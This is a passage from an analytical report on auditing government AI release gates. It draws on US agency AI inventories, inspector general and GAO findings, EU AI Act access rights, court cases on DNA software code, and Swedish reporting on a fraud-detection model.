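FedScoop, a news site that covers US government technology, asked 28 federal agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The table gives some of the results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

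| Agency | What it reported | What an outsider still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place for its one high-impact use; any use below the standard "paused or discontinued" | How many uses it stopped, if any |
| NASA | Proper guardrails in place for its one high-impact use, but an unfinished independent review and unfinished monitoring plans | Why it considered the use compliant |
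| Veterans Affairs | Answers on risk management for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others moved back to pre-deployment or retired | What the four lacked, and whether staff stopped using them |
| Energy | Two Microsoft Copilot assistants at a national laboratory relabelled as not high-impact | Why the label changed |
| Environmental Protection Agency | A records system relabelled as not high-impact; one deployed high-impact use still short of the requirements | Whether that use continued in the meantime |
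| State | One pilot retired; no information on appeals for its two other high-impact uses | Whether people can appeal |

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security did not respond to FedScoop or post an update. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses.

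NASA's case shows the value of detailed records. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the guardrails were in place, but the agency's inventory listed the independent review as not completed. Unless a waiver or the exemption for pilots applied, the use did not meet the conditions. FedScoop could spot the contradiction only because the inventory has a separate field for each practice. If agencies only had to report whether a use was compliant, NASA would presumably have said yes.

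The four systems at Veterans Affairs are the best evidence in the survey that the deadline stopped agencies from using any system. An auditor should still check them, because a clerk can change "deployed" to "pre-deployment" in a spreadsheet while staff keep using the software. Login records from after the change would show whether they did. Even if use stopped, Veterans Affairs may have had other reasons, such as an expiring contract.

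OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer the questions on risk management only for high-impact uses that they have fully deployed. Agencies choose most of the answers from a menu. An agency can therefore report that it has completed an impact assessment without publishing any of it, and it no longer has to answer the questions if it relabels the system as low-risk or as a pilot.

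Homeland Security finally updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE moved a tool for reading licence plates back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025. ICE gave no reason for the change and deleted the tool's answers on safeguards, all of which had previously read "in progress". Pilots are exempt from the required practices only if they are limited in scale and duration, and an outsider can't tell from the inventory whether this one is.

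### What can an outsider infer from a reclassification?

FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that federal agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, classed 12% of them as high-impact and exempted another 110. The exempted uses belonged to categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but officials decided that they did not meet the definition. Agencies exempted about one use for every four they classed as high-impact. The ratio was higher at Homeland Security, which exempted 46 uses and classed 51 as high-impact in its January inventory, and at HHS, which exempted 13 of its nearly 450 uses and classed only two as high-impact.

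An agency may have a good reason for reporting a low share of high-impact uses. NASA had one among 425 and explained that most of its AI is still at the research stage. Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are high-impact, according to a FedScoop headline, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs. HHS's low share is harder to explain, since its work concerns health and OMB presumes that uses with a significant effect on human health are high-impact.

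An agency may lower a classification for several reasons:

- The original label was a mistake. Energy's two Copilot assistants are general office tools, so this is plausible there.
- The system now does less. In 2024, HHS listed a tool that would recommend which reports about the safety of migrant children to handle first. A very similar entry for 2025 covers only extracting data and checking that the forms are complete. If HHS really dropped the ranking, the lower label is easier to defend.
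- Officials now read the scope rule differently.
- The agency could not complete the practices in time.

An outsider who sees only the change of label can infer that some duties no longer apply, but not which of these reasons explains the change. Timing doesn't help much, because the deadline also gave honest officials a reason to review their labels, even though a relabelling in the week of the deadline looks suspicious.

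An auditor can learn more by asking whether the system itself changed, whether the written reason contains facts about this particular system, and whether the required work was unfinished when the label changed. Customs and Border Protection, another part of Homeland Security, downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities and erased its answers on risk management. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, told FedScoop that the agency "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it". If he is right about the work, the agency had less reason to use the downgrade to escape the deadline. But outsiders can no longer see the answers in the current inventory, and the agency gave no justification.

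Checking for labels that were raised also helps. Homeland Security raised one tool, an airport security screening aid, to high-impact. This upgrade is some evidence that officials were reviewing labels in good faith, though reviews that almost always lower the label deserve suspicion.

Many of the exemptions depend on the phrase "principal basis". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be much easier to tell whether AI is part of the process. Her test would be easier to audit, but it would also cover many search tools and office assistants, leaving reviewers less time for the systems that matter.

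In an August 2026 memo, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants generally isn't high-impact. According to the memo, as quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will probably strongly influence who gets the job.

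An auditor can use override rates and seeded cases to test whether the official really reviews the data independently, as with the invented agency's caseworkers. The answer may change after the classification. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An exemption that depends on human review should lapse when the reviewers leave.

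The invented agency could use OPM's reasoning. If its scope rule covered only models that serve as a principal basis for decisions, it could argue that the fraud screen needs no gate because a caseworker reviews every flag. That argument is doubtful when caseworkers have only 12 minutes for each flag, but it would also exempt the screen from the check on wrongful-flag rates.

To test a scope rule, the auditor needs a list of systems that doesn't come from the people who apply the rule. Payments to software vendors are a good place to start. The auditor can then sample systems that never went through the gate, ask two qualified people to classify them without seeing the agency's labels, and compare the results.

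### What inspectors found inside the agencies

Federal inspectors general oversee agencies from within and have the legal power to obtain agency documents. Some of their later findings concern the decisions that outsiders could not see in April.

The SBA had reported no high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general identified a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the inventory. The inspector general disagreed with managers who said the pilot wasn't high-impact "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent" (inspector general, quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

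This is the closest real case to the invented fraud screen. As a pilot, the system might have been exempt from the required practices anyway, but it still belonged in the inventory. Because it was not listed, a reader of the inventory could not have disputed the managers' classification, but the inspector general could ask the managers for their reasons.

The tax inspector general examined the documentation behind the impact assessments for five uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found no testing documentation for four of them. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that, according to managers, staff had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks. That may well be true, but an auditor who arrives later cannot tell whether an undocumented check was ever done. The IRS also committed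 to completing the impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, which suggests that some were still unfinished well after the deadline.

The public would have had trouble discovering any of this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 of these were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. Under an IRS policy, a senior AI official can override a colleague's decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. An auditor with inside access should ask how often that has happened, since an override is the clearest sign that somebody enforces the scope rule.

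The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory, so outsiders depend even more on official auditors there. Officials acknowledged that the department's AI projects don't always closely follow its own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The report it covers, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), recommends that the department define roles and responsibilities for the forum meant to resolve such issues. Even a gate with good written conditions is in doubt when the people around it don't know who can settle a disagreement.

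### Decisions that leave little trace

Inspectors can obtain documents, but some important facts about a release gate are never written down. For instance, an auditor can date the agency's threshold and the vendor's logged tests, but it is hard to establish whether the agency set the threshold before anyone had an idea of the results. The vendor's log for March shows the gap shrinking from 2.6 to 1.5 points. A 2-point limit dated February looks like a real constraint, while one dated April looks like a description of what the model had already achieved. But even the February date isn't conclusive, because the vendor's engineers may have tried the model informally in January and told the agency over the phone that "anything above 2 should be safe".

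Evidence can also fail to reach the person who decides. The auditor can compare the test log with the papers for the launch meeting and show that the papers omitted the 11% figure for disabled claimants. The auditor can't tell from these documents whether someone mentioned the figure aloud, or whether whoever wrote the papers left it out deliberately or thought it unimportant. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information alone whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

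Informal pressure is even harder to detect, because a manager can say "the minister is counting on you" without putting it in writing, and a reluctant signature looks the same as an enthusiastic one. The auditor can look for circumstances that make pressure likely, such as a launch date announced before the tests, a penalty clause for delay, or a project leader whose bonus depends on the system going live. These circumstances don't show that pressure changed the decision.

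Auditors may also be unable to see legal advice. In many countries an organisation may keep its communications with its lawyers confidential, a protection known as privilege. The minutes of the launch meeting might read "the board considered legal advice and approved the launch", with the advice itself removed. The auditor then can't tell whether the lawyers found no problems or warned that the model was probably unlawful. There are good reasons for privilege, since people may stop asking for advice if they fear that outsiders will read it. But a manager can abuse it by copying a lawyer into every awkward email. Privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the auditor can still ask for the test results that the lawyers saw. The auditor can also request a list of the withheld documents with their dates, authors and general subjects, and should state in the report that the legal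 advice behind the decision was not available for review.

The last gap concerns projects that an organisation drops without recording why. FedScoop, citing a GAO study, reports that the SBA deployed a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loans in 2021 and later discontinued it. MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* explains that the agency published no inventories from 2021 through 2024, so nobody could follow the tool in the public record. The tool may have failed a test, or the loan programme may have wound down.

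The current reporting rules would only partly prevent this. An agency must list a retired use in one further inventory and may then omit it. It may also remove the identification numbers from the public version, and without them an outsider can't reliably tell a new project from an old one with a new name. This is also unfortunate for careful agencies. If the invented agency had abandoned two earlier models because they flagged too many honest people, those files would be its best evidence that its gate works.

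### Why approvals don't show that a gate works

An organisation that wants to show that its gate is effective will usually produce a folder of signed approvals. The case against accepting them is short:

1. A gate is effective only if it would block a system that fails its conditions.
2. Records of approvals describe only systems that the gate let through.
3. A gate that lets everything through can produce the same records.
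4. Approvals alone therefore can't show that a gate is effective.

Suppose 5% of the systems that teams propose would fail the conditions. A strict gate blocks all of those, while a rubber stamp approves everything. If a gate approves twenty proposals in a row, and an auditor retests the systems and finds that they all meet the conditions, then all twenty proposals must have been good. The probability of that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, under either gate, so the result doesn't help the auditor tell which kind of gate it is.

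Retesting approved systems is still worthwhile. If one of the twenty had failed the retest, the auditor would know that the gate had let through at least one bad system. But if they all pass, that may be because the engineers were careful, not because the gate works.

The argument's weakest point is the definition in its first premise, because a gate can do good without ever blocking anything. Engineers who know about the 2-point limit may keep working on a model until it passes, which could explain the shrinking gaps in the March log. On this view, a gate with no refusals may be the most successful kind. But a gate deters engineers only if they believe that managers would refuse a failing system, so the auditor still needs evidence of what the managers would do.

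### Six ways to get better evidence

Outsiders can start by counting refusals and delays. A documented refusal because a system failed shows that the gate had real power to stop a launch at least once. A lack of refusals is harder to interpret. If there are 20 proposals and each has a 5% chance of failing, even a gate that refuses every failing system has a 36% chance of refusing none. With 100 proposals the chance falls to about 0.6%, so a large department that has never refused a proposal should explain why. The invented agency has made only one launch decision, which is too few for counting to be informative.

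The reasons for refusals matter as much as the number. ICE began using an AI tool to screen job applicants' résumés in January 2026, before its pre-deployment testing was finished, and had retired the tool by July. The release gate could have stopped the tool late, or ICE could have been responding to scrutiny of its recruitment. An organisation that knows auditors count refusals can also inflate the number by submitting proposals that have no chance of approval.

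An auditor can test the gate directly with seeded cases, which are invented projects whose files should fail. The auditor submits them with the approval of one senior person. In one version the gap is 2.3 points. In another it is 1.5, but the 11% figure for disabled claimants is in an appendix, or the independent review is missing. If the auditor submits ten such files and the gate blocks them all, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it would let through no more than about 26% of similar files. That limit is loose, but letting through even one seeded file would be a serious finding.

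An exercise with an invented project can't reproduce the conditions under which gates tend to fail. Nobody has promised the project to a minister, no vendor is waiting for payment, and refusing it has no consequences. In a small agency, everyone would also know the project doesn't exist, so the auditor could only show managers their own file with a worse number in it and ask what they would do, and they would know the right answer.

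An agency can remove much of the doubt about when it set a threshold by sending the auditor the limit, the measure, the groups and the dataset before testing. Publishing a hash of the document would also prove its date, but the agency could publish separate hashes for limits of 1, 2 and 3 points and later reveal only the convenient one. Sending the document to a single named auditor, who accepts one version and records every amendment, prevents this. The agency could still have tried the model informally beforehand, or chosen a limit so generous that any model would pass.

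An auditor who observes the launch meeting sees which papers the managers had, how long they spent on them and whether anyone asked about disabled claimants. Spending only five minutes on an 80-page file would be worth reporting. However, people behave better when they are observed, and the managers may have made the decision informally the day before. The lawyers may also ask the auditor to leave while they give advice.

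Interviews can recover some of those earlier conversations. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews and governance records in the access that auditors need. The auditor should interview people separately and ask each the same specific questions, such as "When did you first hear that the launch date was fixed?" and "Which result worried you most?" If the project leader says that nobody raised concerns and two engineers independently describe the same argument in April, the auditor has found something that no file contained. If everyone agrees, the evidence is weaker, because colleagues can prepare their answers together or remember only the official version. In a team of four, it is also hard to report what one person said without revealing who said it.

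Whistleblowers can tell the auditor about things the auditor would never have thought to ask about, such as a discarded model or a second set of test results. They need a way to reach the auditor without going through management, and protection against dismissal or a quiet transfer. Even with good protection, a lack of reports is weak evidence that the gate works, because the people who know the relevant facts may be loyal, afraid or unaware that anything was wrong. A report can also be mistaken or come from someone with a grudge, so the auditor should treat it as a reason to look for other evidence.

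With all six, an auditor can often tell whether people take a gate seriously or it exists only on paper. The auditor can still only predict what the managers would have done under heavy pressure, with a failing model and an announced launch date. The closest thing to direct evidence is an earlier occasion when they faced that choice and stopped the launch.

### Evidence from internal audit

An organisation may already employ internal auditors who examine its release gates. Internal audit checks an organisation's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board so that the managers it examines can't edit its conclusions. It is standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what internal audit could do at the companies that build the most advanced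 AI, and much of the analysis would also apply to a benefits agency.

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine the model's behavior. System-level audits cover what surrounds the model, such as access controls, logs and incident response. Governance-level audits cover board oversight, release gates, how staff can escalate concerns, and the controls on overriding decisions. They consider governance audits the cheapest of the three and the slowest to go out of date, because committees and powers change less often than models. A gate's structure does change slowly, but how strictly people apply it can change in a week if a launch is running late.

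Internal audit findings are useful to an external auditor mainly because the internal auditors were there earlier. They may have seen the same gate applied to several projects, and they wrote their findings before anyone planned an external audit of this one. Suppose the agency's internal auditors noted last year that managers had waived a similar limit for a housing-benefit model "in view of the timetable". That finding is a record, made at the time, of the gate failing, and the external auditor would be unlikely to get it from the project team.

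The external auditor should ask for the internal audit plan, the full reports and management's responses, repeat a sample of the checks, and speak to the head of internal audit without managers present. The plan shows whether internal audit was due to examine the release gate. If it never did, its reports on other subjects are not evidence about the gate. The responses matter because managers may have marked a finding as "closed" without changing anything.

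Internal auditors face several of the obstacles described above. They also miss informal conversations, and lawyers may withhold advice from them too. As employees, they may depend on the people they criticise for their next job. Reporting to the board protects them from managers, but does little if the board itself wants the launch, and some public agencies have no board. Gomez and colleagues accept that in-house teams raise more concerns about independence than outside firms do, while outside firms increase the risk to confidential information. They suggest that a company could combine an internal chief auditor with outside specialists. Their paper compares options but doesn't test whether any of them makes a gate stricter.

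The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already points towards separating these roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 requires a provider to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code doesn't apply to the invented agency, but an auditor can use the same categories to record who holds each responsibility for the fraud screen. If the project leader who wants the launch also chooses which test results the board sees and reports that the gate was followed, the agency is relying on one person's account of both the results and the process.

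## Trade secrets, personal data and the legal right to inspect

An internal auditor can open the agency's files as part of the job. An external auditor usually has no legal right to see the model, the test results or the launch papers, so the agency or its vendor can refuse. They may cite trade secrets, privacy, security or the fear that claimants will learn to game the system. Each is a good reason to refuse only some kinds of access.

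### Four grounds for refusal

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The vendor's source code and weights probably qualify, since a competitor who had them could sell the same product. A count of wrongful flags probably doesn't qualify, because although it might embarrass the vendor, a competitor could hardly build anything with it.

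Black-box access is a harder case. If the fraud screen is a simple table of points, anyone who can submit unlimited invented claims could work out the whole table. The vendor can therefore reasonably ask the auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement and to use the queries only for the audit, but it has no good reason to refuse the queries altogether. Vendors can also claim too much as secret. An article in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that claiming proprietary status for basic functions can impede the AI Act's transparency duties. An auditor should ask the vendor to explain how disclosing each item would help a competitor.

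Privacy is a strong objection to handing over claimants' case files, which may mention illnesses, debts and family disputes. It barely applies to source code, version histories or totals for large groups. Claimants never agreed to let an outsider read their files, but the audit is meant to protect them, so an agency that refuses on privacy grounds should offer the data in a safer form.

The security objection applies mainly to copying the model, because a fraudster with a stolen copy could test claims on it until one passed. An auditor who works on the agency's own computers adds little more risk than a new employee would.

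The risk of gaming is a reason not to publish the rules, mainly those about things people can easily change. If the vendor's rule about foreign bank accounts became public, a fraudster could wait a few months before switching accounts. Publishing the effect of country of birth would help few people cheat, because claimants can't change it. A fraudster also couldn't use a wrongful-flag rate of 6.5% to work out what to write on the form. The objection is weaker still when the rules go only to an auditor who keeps them confidential.

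### The industry case for internal assessments

BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability*, an article from 2024 by the software industry's trade association, favours impact assessments that companies carry out themselves. It opposes compulsory outside audits for now, for these reasons:

- AI auditors lack comprehensive standards, strong professional oversight and enough qualified people.
- Companies would have to share secrets and personal data with outsiders whose own security may be poor.
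- Small companies would struggle to pay for an audit, while their existing staff can do an internal assessment.
- Regulators can already request an impact assessment when they investigate a company.

BSA also quotes the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which recommended outside audits for high-risk uses but conceded that internal evaluations are currently "more mature and robust" than independent ones.

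The point about standards is the strongest, and it is largely right for value judgements such as harm ratings. But an auditor doesn't need an AI standard to recalculate an error rate or to check whether a signature predates a launch. Standards also tend to develop from practice, so a government that waits for them may wait a long time. BSA mentioned a draft international standard for AI audits, ISO/IEC 42006, which came out in 2025. It sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, but doesn't explain how to check a wrongful-flag rate.

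BSA's comparison with accountancy weakens its argument about confidentiality. Accountants see their clients' contracts and unpublished results, and BSA notes that professional rules require them to keep client information confidential. A contract can already impose the same duty on a single AI auditor, though BSA could fairly argue for caution about a general mandate because AI auditors have no such profession yet.

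Regulators' investigations are a poor substitute for an audit before launch. They often start after a complaint, and the assessment the regulator receives is still the company's own account. If the invented agency copied its 1.5-point figure from a sales presentation, the regulator will receive the same figure.

BSA is right that audits are a heavier burden for small companies. One audit of a vendor's test results could serve all its customers, which would spread the cost. Someone would still have to check how each customer's staff use the model. BSA accepts that some companies may choose an outside audit for commercial reasons, so its argument is not an objection to an agency inviting one.

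### What the AI Act lets authorities see

Market surveillance authorities have the broadest powers. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, providers must give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data they need for their tasks. Where appropriate, this includes remote access through a programming interface. In the invented case, the authority could demand the individual records from the vendor's test on 10,000 honest claimants, while an outside auditor could only request them.

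The authority can't begin with the source code. It has to make a reasoned request, and two conditions must both hold:

1. The authority needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems.
2. Tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

This order is sensible, because evidence that is easier to obtain is often enough, but an uncooperative vendor could keep arguing that one more test remains. The first condition also makes it harder to get the code to check a FRIA, because it refers to the section of the Act on matters such as accuracy and data quality, and the duty to write a FRIA is in a different section. An authority that suspects the agency's FRIA is false would therefore have to connect its suspicion to one of the technical requirements.

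Even the code may reveal little, because for a machine-learning model it can be a few hundred ordinary lines, while the weights contain what the model learned. The provision on source code doesn't mention weights.

Article 77 of the EU AI Act gives a narrower right to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Before the July 2026 amendments, these bodies could request documentation themselves and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now they ask that authority, which must give them access without undue delay and obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. They keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test, and the authority must involve them closely.

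The new route can help an equality body that employs no engineers, and it spares the agency duplicate requests. But the equality body now depends on another office, which several countries were late in setting up. The authority must organise a test within a "reasonable time", which the article doesn't define. In the invented case, the model flags about 200 people for every month that the test takes.

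Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it afterwards. The rules are strictest for police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own high-risk systems. The technical documentation must stay on their premises, and only staff of the market surveillance authority with the right security clearance may see it. An outside auditor of an asylum authority's own high-risk system may not get even the documents that a benefits agency would readily hand over.

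In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) describe a similar pattern in the rules for general-purpose models, where the public gets a summary of the training content and sensitive information goes to smaller audiences under confidentiality.

None of these articles gives any power to private auditors, journalists or affected people. The one indirect route is through the European Commission's AI Office, which may appoint independent outside auditors to help it supervise the systems for which it is responsible, according to the amended text published by the Future of Life Institute. The Office is mainly responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems in very large online platforms. A small vendor's fraud screen would not normally be among them.

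### The right to an explanation

People affected by an automated decision have a separate right under EU data protection law. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it.

CK asked how the company had reached that result. The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, and the company explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and CK went to court again.

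In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the claimant had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not satisfy this requirement. The company need not disclose the full algorithm. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For the invented fraud screen, such an explanation might read: "You scored 83, and we flag scores of 80 or more. Without the recent change of bank account, you would have scored 53."

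The ruling also requires a company that invokes a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. A country's law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did.

An auditor can make only limited use of this. The right belongs to the person concerned and covers only their own result, not error rates for a group. The ruling also concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and the invented agency would point out that a caseworker reviews every flag. That defence may fail if the review is a formality. The same court held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. An override rate near zero could therefore matter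 in law as well as in the audit. The procedure is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling of 2019 and the one from Luxembourg.

### DNA software in American courts

Some of the deepest inspections by outsiders have taken place in American criminal cases. When a sample contains DNA from several people, crime laboratories use software to calculate how much more likely the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did, and defendants have asked to see the code.

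ProPublica reported that New York City's medical examiner developed one such program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 to 2017. The office successfully opposed requests for the code until July 2016, when federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered it to give the code to the defence in *U.S. v. Johnson*. Her protective order barred the parties from sharing or discussing the code.

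The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that discarded data under certain circumstances. According to Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, the function contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony and peer-reviewed papers. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) later found that 104 of 439 samples triggered it. The function skewed results towards wrongly including people whose DNA was not in a sample.

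An auditor with only the laboratory's documents would have checked a method that the program didn't follow. But the protective order kept other defendants from using Adams's discovery for more than a year. Caproni lifted the order in late 2017 after a motion by ProPublica, which then published the code (ABA Journal, *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*).

TrueAllele, a commercial program from the company Cybergenetics, was at issue in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Its results connected Pickett, who was charged with murder, to a revolver and a ski mask. Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the code, on these terms:

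- The company would choose the time and place, supervise the visit and record it on video.
- The expert could read the code on an isolated computer and take notes only by hand.
- The expert would accept liability for any breach, including an automatic fine of $1,000,000.

The company later dropped its demand that the expert hand over the notes, but kept most of the other terms. Adams, again the defence expert, objected that he could not run the code or email specialists in other fields, and doubted that any expert would accept the liability. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and its co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish. He argued that this made access pointless, but it is also a good reason to let the expert run the program.

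The defence proposed an isolated computer too, but wanted to let the expert use the necessary software and take screenshots of relevant lines. All filings would be sealed, competitors could not take part, and anyone who broke the rules would face civil and criminal penalties.

New Jersey's attorney general argued that access was unnecessary because the state had offered expert testimony, published validation studies and rulings from other courts that accepted TrueAllele. The appeal judges disagreed. No independent study had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method, and Perlin's declaration did not mention that he and his staff had taken part in validation studies. Upturn, a non-profit, added that the version used on Pickett's evidence was newer than every validation study the state had cited.

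The judges ruled that Pickett was entitled to the source code and to records of testing, design, bugs and changes, under a suitable protective order. The ruling covers novel DNA software, and only for challenging its reliability at a pretrial hearing. A defendant must also show a particular need, and the judge considers whether the request is reasonable and specific, and how to protect the company's secrets. The decision was not a finding of fault in TrueAllele. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that reviewers of the program at first had only pen and paper but later won an electronic copy that they could run and test.

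Other courts have ruled differently. In a federal case against a man named Anderson, a district judge accepted TrueAllele's results in 2023, and an appeal court later rejected the argument that he should have had the code. The National Law Review reports that the evidence included 42 validation studies, a false-positive rate of 0.005%, and similar results from five unaffiliated programs, but "similar" overstates their agreement. In Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, an expert who testified for TrueAllele reports that all five programs connected Anderson to the gun, with figures for the strength of that connection ranging from about 1,700 to 17 trillion, a ten-billion-fold difference.

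The comparison is black-box evidence. It supports the conclusion that the DNA pointed to Anderson, but it gives much weaker support for the particular number a jury might hear. In a fraud screen that flags everyone who scores 80 or more, whether someone comes under suspicion depends on their exact score.

### How reporters got round a refusal in Sweden

Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet wanted to examine a machine-learning model that Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used to select people for fraud checks. The agency refused to disclose how the model worked, arguing that the information could help people evade its controls. The reporters got data from an oversight body instead.

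The reporters turned to the Inspectorate for Social Insurance, an independent body that supervises the agency and had obtained data for its own study. The data covered more than 6,000 people the agency had selected for investigation in 2017 over their claims for the care of a sick child. The model had picked most of them, and the agency had picked the rest at random. In an analysis published in November 2024, the reporters found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree more often than others.

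The random cases were especially valuable because they gave the reporters a comparison group that the model hadn't selected. Nothing in the data would have helped anyone avoid being flagged, which suggests that the agency could have released similar totals itself. But by 2024 the data were seven years old, so they were weak evidence about the model then in use. An auditor who is refused access should still find out who else has examined the system, because inspectorates, courts and national audit offices may have copies and follow different disclosure rules.

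### Who can see what

The table compares the rights of the main groups. The rows on authorities and affected people concern EU law.

| Who is asking | What they can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and data sets, and source code as a last resort | Only what it strictly needs |
| Equality body or similar | Documents made under the AI Act, and sometimes a technical test | Has to go through the market surveillance authority, unless another law gives it direct access |
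| Data protection authority | Personal data and all other information it needs for its tasks | Its tasks concern data protection |
| Person subject to an automated decision | An explanation of their own result | No right to the full algorithm |
| Defendant in New Jersey | Source code and development records of novel DNA software | Has to show a particular need and obey a protective order |
| Journalist | Official records under freedom of information law | Exemptions for secrets, privacy and law enforcement |
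| Private auditor | Whatever the agency and the vendor agree to | Either can refuse |

### Access by contract

Most of a private auditor's access therefore depends on a contract. The agency can't pass on rights it doesn't have, so its contract with the vendor matters as much as its contract with the auditor.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) shows how a buyer can end up without the data rights it needs. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four US federal departments and agencies, a sample too small and selective to represent the whole government. In one purchase, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) contracted for AI to assess damage after disasters. FEMA had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract, and officials could not share the model's outputs with federal and state partners. If the invented agency signed a similar contract, it might be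 unable to show its flags to an auditor.

In the other purchase, for software to help communities plan for disasters, FEMA used an existing contract to meet its deadlines. Officials told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years. But using the existing contract limited the terms FEMA could add, and officials could not require the vendor to carry out tests after the award. A benefits agency that saves time this way may have no right to a new test when the vendor updates the model.

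Agencies sometimes acquire AI without negotiating terms for it because they didn't set out to buy it. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, acquired maintenance software that came with a chatbot it had not asked for. Federal guidance from April 2025 requires contract terms on data and intellectual property, and encourages agencies to test AI before and after they buy it. But none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, so one office could easily repeat another's mistake. All four agreed to start collecting these lessons.

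Besides covering the records described earlier, the invented agency's contract should let it disclose material to an auditor who accepts the same confidentiality terms, and let the auditor run new tests after every update. The vendor's suppliers should have matching duties. The contract should also name someone who can quickly settle disputes over what is secret, or the vendor can delay the audit until after the launch. Claimants aren't parties to the contract, so they generally can't use the agency's audit rights if the agency decides not to.

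### Four compromises and what they cost

A vendor that won't release a copy of its model may still let the auditor examine it under controlled conditions. The simplest arrangement is a reading room, where the auditor studies the code or documents on an isolated computer at the vendor's office. This works well for a simple scoring table, but it is nearly useless for a program the size of TrueAllele unless the auditor can also run the code. The auditor should insist on being able to run the code, get screenshots of relevant passages, and consult other experts who accept the same terms. A court or arbitrator should decide the penalty for a breach, because few auditors could risk an automatic fine of $1,000,000.

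In a secure computing environment, the auditor runs tests on the real model and data but can take out only approved results. The host usually blocks small counts because they could identify people. If the model wrongly flags 8 of 90 honest claimants from a minority group, and the host blocks every count below 10, the auditor can't report the 8.9% rate, although it may be the most important result in the audit.

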